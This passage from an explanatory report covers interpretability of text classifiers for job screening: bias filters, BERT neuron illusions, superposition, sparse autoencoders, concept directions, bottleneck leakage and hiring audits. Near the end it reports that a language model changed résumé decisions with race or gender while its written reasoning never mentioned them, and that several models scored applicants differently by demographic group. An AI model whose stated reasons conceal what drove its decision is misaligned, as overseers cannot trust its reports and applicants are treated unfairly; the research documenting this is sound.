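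In the second experiment, the team tried to reduce gender bias. One classifier separated surgeons from nurses, using biographies from Bias in Bios, and another detected abusive language. The gap in false positives is the difference between the overall false positive rate and the rate for texts that mention men, plus the same difference for women. The gap in false negatives is calculated the same way. Besides the crowdworkers, one annotator switched off every filter whose main phrases contained a gendered word.

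| Task and who chose the filters | Filters off, of 30 | Macro F1 | Gap in false positives | Gap in false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or nurse: nobody | 0 | 0.950 | 0.250 | 0.338 |
| Surgeon or nurse: crowdworkers | 11.3 | 0.934 | 0.163 | 0.149 |
| Surgeon or nurse: annotator | 12 | 0.933 | 0.118 | 0.085 |
| Abusive or not: nobody | 0 | 0.783 | 0.232 | 0.212 |
| Abusive or not: crowdworkers | 12 | 0.770 | 0.303 | 0.220 |
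| Abusive or not: annotator | 18 | 0.743 | 0.205 | 0.184 |

The crowdworkers reduced the bias in the occupation classifier but increased it in the abuse classifier. Many filters responded to both gender and legitimate evidence. For example, "She supervises nursing students" is about both nursing and a woman, and "these girls are terrible" is both abusive and gendered. The workers kept such filters because they were relevant to the task. Switching off a filter removes everything it detects, so when the annotator switched these off, the bias fell, but the abuse classifier also lost real evidence of abuse and its macro F1 fell by four points.

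The third experiment tested classifiers on texts from a new source. A network trained on newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity had learned to associate names such as Keith, Gregg and Schneider with atheism. About 14 of its 30 filters were switched off based on crowdworkers' answers. Macro F1 then fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on posts from the same newsgroups, but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about religion, where those names were useless. A classifier trained on clothing reviews had learned to treat phrases like "my 3 year old" as evidence of a happy customer. After the workers' corrections, its macro F1 on music reviews rose only from 0.695 to 0.701.

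An employer could use the method in the same way to find a filter that responds to the name of a particular recruiter or university. However, larger networks require more judgements. Ten people judging 30 filters make 300 judgements, but they would have to make 7,680 for the usual version of BERT, which has 768 features before its output layer. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest switching off whole attention heads instead.

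### One neuron with several apparent meanings

A single number in a network's layer is often called a neuron. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for meanings in the neurons of BERT's final layer, using the list of 768 numbers that developers commonly take as a summary of a whole text. They used BERT as released, without training it for a classification task, and ran it on 624,712 sentences from four collections. The sentences with the highest values for neuron 221 had a clear theme in each of these three:

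- In questions from the website Quora, they asked about the meaning of songs.
- In passages from Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date.
- In novels, characters took objects out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

Anyone who had used only one collection would probably have given the neuron a confident but wrong name. To find out how common this was, the team showed each list of ten sentences to two annotators without telling them how the sentences had been chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 percent of the lists from single neurons and 82 percent of the lists from random directions (mixtures of all 768 numbers with random weights), but in only 14 percent of the lists of random sentences. Across the four collections, the annotated neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns each.

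Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. First, each collection occupies its own region of BERT's embedding space, so a neuron's highest values in each collection come from different kinds of sentence. Second, BERT places similar sentences near one another, so the ten sentences with the highest values are often neighbours and share a topic even if the neuron doesn't represent that topic. Third, people vary in how readily they see patterns. One annotator found an average of 0.56 patterns per list, and another found 1.6.

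A developer who names a feature based on nurses' applications needs to test whether the name still fits before using it on drivers' applications, or if the hospital changes its application form.

### Training rewards accuracy, not names

People sometimes misname a feature, but often it has no simple name. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) traces this to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation and human reasoning, using a spam filter as an example. People recognise spam by its type, such as a phishing message or a stranger's request for help moving a fortune out of Nigeria. The filter, by contrast, adds up weights for separate words, without needing the idea of a scam.

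Her argument applies even more strongly to hidden features, because training determines the features as well as their weights. Training adjusts the features to reduce errors and does not favor ones that people can name. "Am so grateful" and "go wrong" could share a filter because both indicated a positive review. Giving each phrase its own filter would have made the network easier to explain but not necessarily more accurate.

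A classifier may also learn a useful pattern that people have no concept for. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) decline to define features as things people understand, because a model that predicts protein folding might discover a chemical structure before chemists do. In hiring, a feature might activate more strongly for applications with short sentences, past-tense verbs and few adjectives, because recruiters had tended to invite people who wrote that way. A developer could describe this pattern in detail, but calling it "confidence" or "clarity" would imply that the network had learned more than the pattern itself.

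### Layers with arbitrary axes

Even when a network represents two familiar concepts perfectly, neither may have a neuron of its own. Suppose a network computes an applicant's experience, E, and qualifications, Q, but stores them as two mixtures:

first number = 0.6E + 0.8Q

second number = 0.8E − 0.6Q

With E = 1 for experience and Q = 2 for qualifications, the two neurons store 2.2 and −0.4. The next layer can recover both values exactly, with experience as 0.6 × 2.2 + 0.8 × (−0.4) = 1 and qualifications as 0.8 × 2.2 − 0.6 × (−0.4) = 2. Each neuron responds to both concepts, so naming either one after a single concept would be wrong.

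Elhage and colleagues point out that if a programmer remixes the numbers in a word embedding and reverses the change in the next layer's weights, the network gives exactly the same outputs. The embedding's individual numbers, or axes, are therefore no more meaningful than any other direction. The same is true of the list of numbers that a transformer passes from layer to layer. The result for random directions in BERT fits this explanation, but it could also have occurred because similar sentences lie close together.

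Kim's filters are different because the network applies a function, such as setting negative values to zero, to each one separately. Remixing the filters before that step would change the output. This makes features more likely to line up with individual neurons, but doesn't guarantee it.

### More features than dimensions

A layer can also represent more features than it has numbers, which researchers call superposition. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates it with three colours stored in two dimensions. The same arrangement works for three occupations in job applications. Draw three arrows of length 1 from the same point, 120 degrees apart, and let each stand for one occupation:

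- nursing: (1, 0)
- welding: (−0.5, 0.87)
- accounting: (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores an application by adding the arrows for the occupations it mentions. To read an occupation back, it multiplies each of the two stored numbers by the matching number in that occupation's arrow and adds the products.

| Occupations mentioned | Stored numbers | Nursing | Welding | Accounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
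| Nursing | 1, 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Nursing and welding | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the application mentions only nursing, the welding reading is −0.5 instead of 0. This error, called interference, is harmless if the network sets negative values to zero. If the application mentions both nursing and welding, each reading is 0.5 instead of 1, and setting negative values to zero doesn't correct this. If it mentions all three occupations, every reading is 0, the same as if it mentioned none of them.

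Sharing space therefore causes little interference only if the features seldom occur together. If each occupation appears independently in 5 percent of applications, about 10 percent of the applications that mention nursing also mention at least one of the other two. If each appears in half of them, 75 percent do. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions. In the hospital's classifier, a rare qualification would be more likely to share space than "nurse" would.

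Elhage and colleagues observed this in small networks they trained to compress five artificial features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were often present, a network stored the two most important ones and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Larger layers have room for many more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

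Superposition is harder to undo than arbitrary axes. With arbitrary axes, a researcher who found the right two directions for experience and qualifications could read both exactly. But three occupations can't each have a separate axis in two dimensions, so their readings interfere even if the researcher knows all three directions. Either problem can make a neuron respond to several things, so *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) defines superposition by whether the features' directions overlap and whether a network can still read the features back, rather than by how individual neurons behave.

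The small networks prove that superposition can happen, but Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. In the experiment, they chose the five features. In a trained classifier, the features are usually unknown, so researchers estimate them with tools such as sparse autoencoders and have no list of correct answers to check the estimates against.

### Hidden features that do match concepts

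Some hidden features have descriptions that hold up when tested. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues cite work by Karpathy and colleagues (2015) on an LSTM that processed text one character at a time. One of its memory cells tracked the length of the current line, and others tracked whether the text was inside quotation marks or brackets. These descriptions are unusually easy to check because a simple program can calculate the correct value at every character.

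In image classifiers, the best-known examples are neurons that detect curves. According to Elhage and colleagues, some researchers doubted early claims that some neurons have clear meanings, so others studied a few neurons in great detail. Researchers have also found similar neurons in separately trained networks, which would be unlikely if observers had only imagined the meanings.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) adds evidence from language models. It studies neurons that each promote one particular next word, and argues that they are less prone to the illusion seen in BERT because they should promote that word in any context. For each neuron, the texts that activated it most came from at least two different collections. But the paper considered only the neurons' highest values, so their behaviour at ordinary values remains untested.

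Bolukbasi and colleagues also found some consistent meanings in BERT. They sorted the sentences in each collection by a neuron's value, divided them into five equal groups, and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from one group to the next. If the order were random, a pair of neuron and word would pass this test 1.7 percent of the time in one collection and almost never in all four. But about 13,000 of some 700,000 pairs (1.9 percent) passed in all four. The words that passed most often in the combined data were common ones such as "can", "is" and "she", rather than topics like song titles. Because the test covers the whole range of a neuron's values, it can find gradual trends that don't show in the top ten sentences.

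Shi and colleagues warn that a network may not use a feature even if people can describe it well. For example, a filter might respond to every mention of parental leave and nothing else but have an output weight of zero, so it never affects who gets an interview. A developer can check the output weight directly in a network like Kim's, but in a deeper network they have to change the feature's value and run the classifier again.

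## Attempts to obtain features that people can name

Researchers have tried three ways to get features with reliable names. They split a trained network's activity into parts, look for the direction of a concept they already have in mind, or build a classifier whose decisions depend on named concepts. Starting from a known concept has worked best in tests, but it can only find concepts that researchers thought to look for.

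### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the activity of the first. It takes the list of numbers that a layer computes for a token, turns it into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, and rebuilds the original numbers from the few entries that remain. Each entry in the longer list is a feature with its own direction:

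rebuilt activity = sum of (feature value × feature direction) + constant

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on Google's language model Gemma 2 2B that turned each list of 2,304 numbers into 73,728 features, with between 80 and 320 active at a time. The design assumes superposition, meaning that a layer represents more features than it has numbers.

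Training minimises two costs at once:

loss = (activity − rebuilt activity)² + λ × sum of the feature values

The squared difference keeps the reconstruction accurate. The other term penalises active features, and λ sets how strongly. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the K highest values.

No term in this formula depends on human concepts. In the network that stored three occupations in two numbers, an application that mentions nursing and welding produces 0.5 and 0.87. An autoencoder with one direction per occupation can rebuild these numbers by setting nursing and welding to 1. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.2. An autoencoder with a direction that points at (0.5, 0.87) needs only one active feature, which reduces the penalty to 0.1. If enough applicants have done both jobs, training may therefore create a single feature for the combination.

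A general feature can also stay at zero when a more specific one is active. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, describe a feature for words that start with L, which may be zero on "lion" because a separate feature for "lion" is active. Likewise, a feature for nursing qualifications might be zero for an applicant who wrote "RN" because "RN" has its own feature, and a developer would be wrong to conclude that the applicant had no qualification.

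People can't inspect and name tens of thousands of features one by one, so researchers leave this to a language model. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the model proposes a label from texts with high and low values for a feature, then marks which other texts fit the label. The researchers compare its answers with the feature's actual values. For features from speeches in the US Congress, this produced labels such as "Postal Service or postal reform" and "A person named Katie or Kathryn". The comparison does test the label, but the test is easy to pass if the texts with low values have nothing to do with the label. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, counts a label as well supported only if it also passes a test with near misses, which are texts that resemble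 those the label describes but don't fit it. For the label "missing qualification", a near miss would be "Criminal convictions: no".

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler classifiers

If the features correspond to real concepts, a classifier built on a small number of them should do well, especially when training data are scarce or unreliable. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had run on the front page or whether a tweet was happy. They ran the texts through Gemma 2 9B and recorded its activity at the last token. They then picked the 16 or 128 autoencoder features whose averages differed most between "yes" and "no" texts and fitted a logistic classifier to them. For comparison, they trained five ordinary kinds of classifier directly on the activity.

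They then simulated a developer who tries every method, keeps the one that does best on validation data and uses it on new texts. When the autoencoder was added to the developer's options, it did best on the validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, but average performance on the new texts fell slightly. The autoencoder also gave no meaningful improvement when examples were few, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong. When the new texts differed in kind from the training texts, ordinary logistic classifiers often did better.

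One of those tasks was to detect the phrase "living room" after the language of the texts had changed. The top eight features included one labelled as mentions of living rooms and another labelled as objects and materials related to scientific experiments. The living-room feature alone did slightly better than all eight together. The selection rule had picked the right feature along with others that only happened to differ between the two groups of training texts.

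In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar results in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025). The team tried to detect harmful requests to a chatbot. A linear classifier on the model's raw activity was almost perfect, even on kinds of request missing from its training data. A classifier restricted to one autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. A classifier with about 20 features could, but it did noticeably worse than the raw-activity classifier on the new kinds of request. Linear classifiers trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity were also worse on new kinds of request, so the autoencoder had lost some of the relevant information.

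As a result, the team gave research on sparse autoencoders lower priority, though it kept them as a tool. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) reports that by December 2025 the team had moved from seeking complete explanations of models towards work it could check on practical tasks.

Two researchers worked on both studies, so the results aren't fully independent. But Peng and colleagues describe a separate evaluation by Wu and colleagues on 500 concepts, in which four simpler methods beat the autoencoder. One of these methods was asking a language model whether the concept was present.

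Some later comparisons look better for autoencoders. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite work by Gallifant and colleagues in which classifiers built on autoencoder features beat classifiers built on the last token's activity. The choice of baseline matters, because when Kantamneni and colleagues let ordinary classifiers use every token too, much of the apparent advantage of autoencoder classifiers that used every token disappeared.

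### Two training runs, different features

A less accurate classifier might still be worth having if its features were the ones the network used. In that case, two autoencoders trained on the same network should find the same features. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random numbers from which training started. They matched each feature in one autoencoder with the closest feature in the other, and counted it as shared if the two had similar directions and responded to similar activity.

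The two runs shared 42 percent of their features for Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30 percent for the much larger Llama 3 8B. Even among nine runs on Pythia, about 35 percent of a run's features appeared in none of the others. An older design that used the penalty formula above was more consistent than the version that keeps the K highest values.

The unshared features were harder to label on average than the shared ones, but some had excellent labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its behaviour well. The other run had no similar feature. A hospital that trained one autoencoder and read through its labels might or might not find "gap in employment" among them, depending on the random start.

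Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives one useful way of dividing up a network's activity, rather than the list of features the network uses. However, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that features which differ between runs still cover, as a group, the same part of the network's activity. In the earlier example, experience and qualifications lie in one plane, and two runs may find the same plane but draw different axes in it. Since the names belong to the axes, they may still differ between runs.

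Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial activity built from known features, so they could check which features were recovered. They packed 3,200 features into 100 numbers, with about 20 active at a time, and made some far more common than others, as in real text. Four kinds of autoencoder each accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the activity, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. The recovered features were almost all among the most common. This is a problem for auditing job applications, because an auditor can already guess that "nurse" matters and needs help with the rare cases.

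They also trained autoencoders on real language models after fixing some of the parts at random values, or holding them close to random values. These versions did nearly as well as fully trained ones on the standard measures:

| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| How well labels fit the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

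The experiment shows that a high score for readable labels is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own features. It doesn't prove that trained features are meaningless, because the partly random versions could still learn a good deal. In one of them, each direction could turn up to about 37 degrees from its random start, which leaves plenty of room to learn in thousands of dimensions.

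### Searching for concepts nobody had listed

Peng and colleagues argue that most of the negative results come from the wrong kind of task. In those tests, the researcher names a concept and the autoencoder has to detect it, and simpler methods do that well. An autoencoder is more useful when the researcher doesn't know which concept to ask about. For example, it can list thousands of candidate concepts in news headlines, and a researcher can then check which are associated with more clicks.

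Even the sceptical report from Google DeepMind supports this. While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, because only the harmless examples contained questions. They corrected the data before training the classifiers, which also helped the linear classifiers that later beat the autoencoder. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults in other data with simpler tools, by looking at the texts that a linear classifier scored highest.

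*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) applies the idea to text classifiers. Its tool, SAEfarer, displays the passages that activate a feature, lets the user test whether a new text activates it, and tabulates the classifier's correct and incorrect predictions on the texts where the feature is active. One feature in a classifier of news topics responded to sports statistics. A developer at the hospital could use such a table to find that most wrongly rejected applicants share a feature, say "work history given as a table". That would be worth investigating even if another training run would have divided the texts differently.

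It would still only be a lead, because a feature that goes with mistakes need not cause them. For a test that changes the feature's value, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the change to the original activity:

new activity = old activity + (new feature value − old feature value) × feature direction

Using the autoencoder's rebuilt activity instead would also remove whatever it had failed to reconstruct, and the decision might change for that reason alone.

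Even a careful edit can mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case from Makelov and colleagues in which an edit changed a model's answer through a route that was inactive in normal use. The edit controlled the model but didn't show how the model had reached its original answer.

### Finding and removing a known concept

A researcher who already has a concept in mind can skip the autoencoder. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, did this for race and gender in language models that decide whom to interview. They took the directions from a set of invented texts in which names, pronouns or explicit statements signalled a person's race and gender. The method, which they applied at every layer, has four steps:

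1. Average the network's activity over the texts for each group, such as men and women.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by how much it usually varies, and scale the result to length 1. This is the concept's direction.
3. Calculate how far each group's average lies along the direction, and take the midpoint.
4. When the model processes a résumé, move the activity for every token along the direction until it reaches the midpoint.

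As a formula, the last step is:

new activity = old activity − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction

Suppose a layer has two numbers and the gender direction is (0.6, 0.8). Men average 3 along it and women average 1, so the midpoint is 2. A token with activity (2.5, 1.5) has a position of 0.6 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 2.7. The program moves it to the midpoint by subtracting 0.7 times the direction, which gives (2.08, 0.94). Every token ends up at 2, whatever the applicant's gender, and activity at right angles to the direction doesn't change.

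Karvonen and Marks tested this on real résumés for information technology jobs, changing only the signs of race or gender. In a simple set-up with instructions not to discriminate, four open models' interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by less than 2 percentage points. Adding a company's name, location and description of its culture brought the bias back. In Mistral Small 24B, the gap grew from 2 points to 11. Whenever the models were biased, they favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. After the edit, the gaps were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5.

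The edit also worked when the models had to infer race. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college alumni network to anonymised résumés. The models favoured applicants linked to Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. Removing the race direction eliminated most of this gap, even though the direction came from the invented texts, which had nothing to do with these colleges. This is the strongest evidence that the direction represented race rather than a list of names.

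The side effects varied by model. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, Mistral Small lost 0.10 points and Gemma 2 27B lost 0.48, but Gemma 3 12B lost 3.71. In settings without bias, the average share of applicants accepted changed by at most 1.8 percent.

Finding a feature for one chosen concept is much easier than naming everything a network uses. The researcher supplies the name and two groups of texts, then subtracts one group's average activity from the other's. It doesn't matter how many other features the network has or how they overlap, as long as they are about equally common in both groups. An autoencoder has to account for all of the activity at once, without examples of any concept, and someone must then work out what each feature means. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a comparison of methods for making a model answer in a chosen language. Using the difference between group averages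 in the raw activity scored 84.5, against 42.3 for the same calculation on autoencoder features. The two methods used different layers, so the autoencoder may not explain the whole gap.

The two groups of texts have to differ only in the intended concept. If the hospital used its own files, and most of the women were nurses and most of the men were porters, the difference between the averages would mix gender with nursing. Removing that difference would also remove evidence about nursing that the hospital needs.

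Karvonen and Marks covered only two racial groups and two genders, and the résumés usually came without a detailed job description. Their edit needs access to the model's internal activity, so they could measure bias in commercial models such as GPT-4o but could not use the edit to remove it. The edit also would not have uncovered a preference for people who row or play the cello unless someone had suspected one.

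### Classifiers built on named concepts

A concept bottleneck model has its names from the start. One part of the network estimates a list of concepts, and a simple classifier makes the decision from those estimates alone. A hospital might use three:

score = 2.0 × certificate + 1.0 × ward experience + 0.5 × night work − 2.0

Suppose the network estimates 0.9 for certificate, 0.8 for ward experience and 0 for night work. The score is 0.6, and the applicant gets an interview. If a recruiter sees that the 0.9 came from the phrase "no certificate", she can change that estimate to 0. The score then falls to −1.2, the classifier rejects the applicant, and anyone can see that the missing certificate is the reason.

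In early versions, experts chose the concepts and labelled the examples. For text, developers now often ask a language model to propose the concepts or label the examples. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) lists several such systems, including Text Bottleneck Models and Concept Bottleneck LLMs.

The main problem is leakage, where an estimate carries information beyond the concept it is named after. Suppose past recruiters preferred graduates of one university, which isn't on the list of concepts. The network could give certified applicants from that university 0.95 for "certificate" and other certified applicants 0.85. Both values correctly indicate a certificate, but the favoured graduates get 0.2 points more. An auditor reading the formula would find no mention of a university.

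*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example of a model that had to predict whether a person was male and encoded the name of a basketball team in its value for "young". Such leakage doesn't reduce accuracy, so ordinary tests miss it. One way to expose it is to let the final classifier use only concepts that should be irrelevant to the decision. If the classifier still predicts well, the values of those concepts must contain other information.

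Training both parts of the network together encourages leakage, because it rewards any estimate that improves the final decision. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025), earlier research found considerable leakage under joint training even when the concepts were uncorrelated. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a simple remedy, which is to round each estimate to 0 or 1. In the hospital's model, 0.95 and 0.85 both become 1, so the university's advantage disappears. But an uncertain 0.55 also becomes 1, so a vague reference to training would count as much as a certificate number.

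Other designs add a channel that passes unnamed information to the final classifier. This reduces the need to hide information in the concepts, but the decision then depends partly on unnamed features. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that accuracy can fall substantially when researchers close the channel. That isn't surprising if the list of concepts is incomplete, as it probably would be for job applications.

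In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) avoid a fixed list of features for images by having a language model describe each picture and training a text classifier on the descriptions. They consider this free of leakage by construction. It would help little with job applications, which are already text, because the employer would still have a text classifier to explain.

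### Planted features in 200 cover letters

Someone still has to decide which concepts belong on the list. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) propose a way to find these concepts in the documents in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*. They tested it on 200 cover letters that a language model wrote in response to a real Google advertisement for a security software engineer.

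Planting features in the letters gave them a known answer, much as invented tokens do in tests of relevance scores. They planted 18:

- eight main features: years of experience, education, prestige of school, number of languages, products launched, coverage of the required skills, prestige of employers, and fluency of the prose
- six skills that each letter either mentions or doesn't, such as Python
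- four rarer features with three levels, such as open-source work or security certifications, of which each letter has exactly two

Sixteen of the eighteen features were targets. The other two were controls, because skill coverage only combines the separate skills and fluent prose has no bearing on the job. The team kept the features nearly independent of one another and limited their correlation with letter length.

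In this method, a language model compares two letters at a time and describes in free text how they differ and which is stronger on each point. Another call to a language model groups these remarks, so that "more years in industry" and "longer career" become one feature. For every pair and feature, the program then records 1 if the model rated the first letter stronger on that feature, −1 if it rated the second stronger and 0 if the comparison doesn't include the feature.

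A statistical model works back from these records to a score for each letter on each feature. It assumes that the language model is more likely to mention a feature when the letters differ more on it, and more likely to favour the letter with the higher score:

chance of a mention = σ( log(2 cosh Δ) + γ )

chance of favouring the first letter, if mentioned = σ( Δ + β )

Δ is the first letter's score minus the second's, and σ is the logistic function. The function log(2 cosh Δ) grows with the size of the difference, whichever letter scores higher. γ reflects how readily the language model mentions this feature, and β reflects any preference the model has for the letter it reads first.

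With γ = −2 and β = 0.2, the language model would mention experience in 21 percent of comparisons between equally experienced applicants, and in 50 percent when the scores differ by 2. A feature that the model seldom mentions for a pair is therefore probably similar in both letters. When the scores differ by 2 and the model mentions experience, it favours the stronger letter 90 percent of the time if that letter comes first and 86 percent if it comes second.

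The program searches for the scores that make all the records most probable, with a penalty on extreme scores. It then discards features whose scores the comparisons don't determine well, which reduced 32 features to 21. Arnaudo and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the true scores as the number of documents grows, but the proof covers only a single feature and requires comparing every pair of documents. For 200 letters that would be 19,900 pairs, but the program compares only some of them.

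The main alternative was to give GPT-5.4 all the letters in one prompt and ask it for distinguishing features and instructions for scoring them. A cheaper model, GPT-5.4 mini, then scored each letter. In another version, several copies of a model each read a sample of the letters, and the program merged their lists. The team also repeated the scoring with slightly different prompts and averaged the results to check whether spending more money would close the gap.

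In the table, a planted feature counts as found if the scores for some discovered feature follow it closely enough. It counts as found and named if that discovered feature's name also matches. "Clean" features follow exactly one planted feature. The last column measures how strongly clean features correlate with planted features they shouldn't reflect, so lower is better.

| Method | Cost ($) | Features reported | Found, of 16 | Average correlation | Found and named, of 16 | Clean features | Stray correlation |
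|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs and statistical model | 3.45 | 21 | 16 | 0.850 | 16 | 16 | 0.090 |
| One prompt | 0.26 | 21 | 13 | 0.732 | 13 | 13 | 0.109 |
| One prompt, repeated scoring | 3.42 | 21 | 13 | 0.787 | 13 | 14 | 0.118 |
| Several samples | 2.35 | 23 | 12 | 0.702 | 11 | 11 | 0.110 |
| Several samples, repeated scoring | 3.27 | 23 | 12 | 0.737 | 11 | 11 | 0.113 |
| All features from pairs, scored by prompt | 3.67 | 32 | 15 | 0.763 | 14 | 13 | 0.093 |
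| The same, repeated scoring | 6.55 | 32 | 16 | 0.860 | 16 | 14 | 0.104 |
| Reliable features from pairs, scored by prompt | 3.60 | 21 | 15 | 0.792 | 15 | 14 | 0.098 |
| The same, repeated scoring | 6.54 | 21 | 16 | 0.868 | 16 | 14 | 0.103 |

The single prompt missed three of the 16 planted features, and repeated scoring didn't recover them, so GPT-5.4 had failed to detect them in the first place. Most of the improvement came from the pairwise comparisons. Using features from those comparisons, ordinary prompting with repeated scoring also found all 16, and its average correlation was slightly higher than the statistical model's. The statistical model helped by removing unreliable features and separating the rest more cleanly, and it cost about half as much as repeated scoring. The single prompt was still by far the cheapest method, and finding 13 of the 16 features for 26 cents may be enough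 for a first look.

These figures come from one full run on one set of letters. With real letters, the method would have to separate features that nearly always occur together, because applicants with long careers tend to have launched more products and worked for better-known employers. A language model wrote the letters and language models compared them, so the planted differences may have been easier to notice than they would be in letters by people. The letters had no hiring outcomes, so the experiment can't show which features recruiters care about.

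Arnaudo and colleagues also tested the method on real texts, from a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and credit replies that change their mind. The method found 29 features of replies, such as concrete illustrations and a confrontational tone, and kept 16 as reliable. The task was to pick the more persuasive of two replies, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Predictions from the 16 features were right 62.1 percent of the time, compared with 61.6 percent for unnamed embeddings and 63.8 percent for more than 3,000 features from earlier research. Reply length alone gave 59.3 percent. Using named features therefore reduced accuracy little or not at all, but none of the methods was very accurate, and nobody knows what the complete list of features should have been.

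### Features of the letters and features of the classifier

Comparing letters in pairs shows how they differ, but a given classifier may tell them apart in other ways. Arnaudo and colleagues never ran a separate hiring classifier on the letters. If the hospital used their method on its applications, it might get a sound list of features with "years of experience" at the top, while its classifier relied on short sentences and past-tense verbs. If experienced applicants tended to write that way, the scores for experience could still predict the classifier's decisions well. To find out whether the classifier used experience or style, the hospital would have to change the stated experience in some applications, keep the style the same, and run the classifier again.

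An employer could avoid the problem by training a new linear classifier on the discovered features. Each feature's contribution to a decision would then be exact, as in a bag of words. But a language model would supply the feature values, so the employer would have to check that a high value for "experience" didn't partly reflect the prestige of the companies where the applicant had worked.

Arnaudo and colleagues also suggest using a language model's stated reasons to audit its choices between documents. This assumes that the reasons include what influenced the choice. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when only the signs of race or gender changed. The model's written reasoning didn't mention race or gender for any of the 63.

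## Hiring systems in use: audits, court cases and duties to explain

Outsiders seldom learn how an employer's screening software uses the words of an application. Researchers have tested a few products by changing an application and comparing the results, and journalists have described others. In the two main American lawsuits, the courts have not ruled on whether the software's screening was unlawful. European law gives some applicants a right to an explanation, but a list of word scores would rarely satisfy it. American rules mostly require notice or statistics instead of reasons.

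### Amazon's abandoned CV model

In 2014 Amazon began building software that rated job applicants from one to five stars. Reuters described the project in 2018, based on accounts from insiders. The models had been trained on ten years of applications, most of them from men. They gave lower ratings to CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and to graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers made the models neutral to those terms but had no guarantee that other terms wouldn't have the same effect. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

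Reuters published no weights or test results, so its story rests on testimony. It reported that the models also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' CVs. A developer reading a list of word scores would notice a penalty for "women's" at once, but could take a high score for "executed" as sensible evidence of experience. Neutralising a few terms also leaves many others that indicate gender, which is why Parasurama and Sedoc's models could still guess gender from résumés without gendered words.

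### Tests on commercial tools and language models

In *Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected Influences on AI Personality Prediction in Hiring*, Rhea and colleagues (2022) tested Humantic AI and Crystal, two products sold to employers that predict an applicant's personality from a CV or an online profile. Crystal frequently gave the same CV different personality scores depending on whether it was a PDF or plain text. Humantic AI kept linking applicants to outside data, often incorrectly.

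These are measurements of real products, and they didn't require knowing the applicants' true personalities. Personality doesn't depend on file format, so if the same CV gets different scores in two formats, at least one score must be wrong. A heat map could easily have missed the fault, because both files contain the same words. Software that extracts text from a PDF sometimes scrambles the columns, which would give a network different phrases, but an outside auditor can't tell whether that happened.

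*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared five general models as CV screeners: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. The models scored about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs, each with a randomly assigned gender and race. Women tended to score higher than men with similar qualifications, and Black men tended to score lower. At a given cutoff, the differences could change an applicant's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

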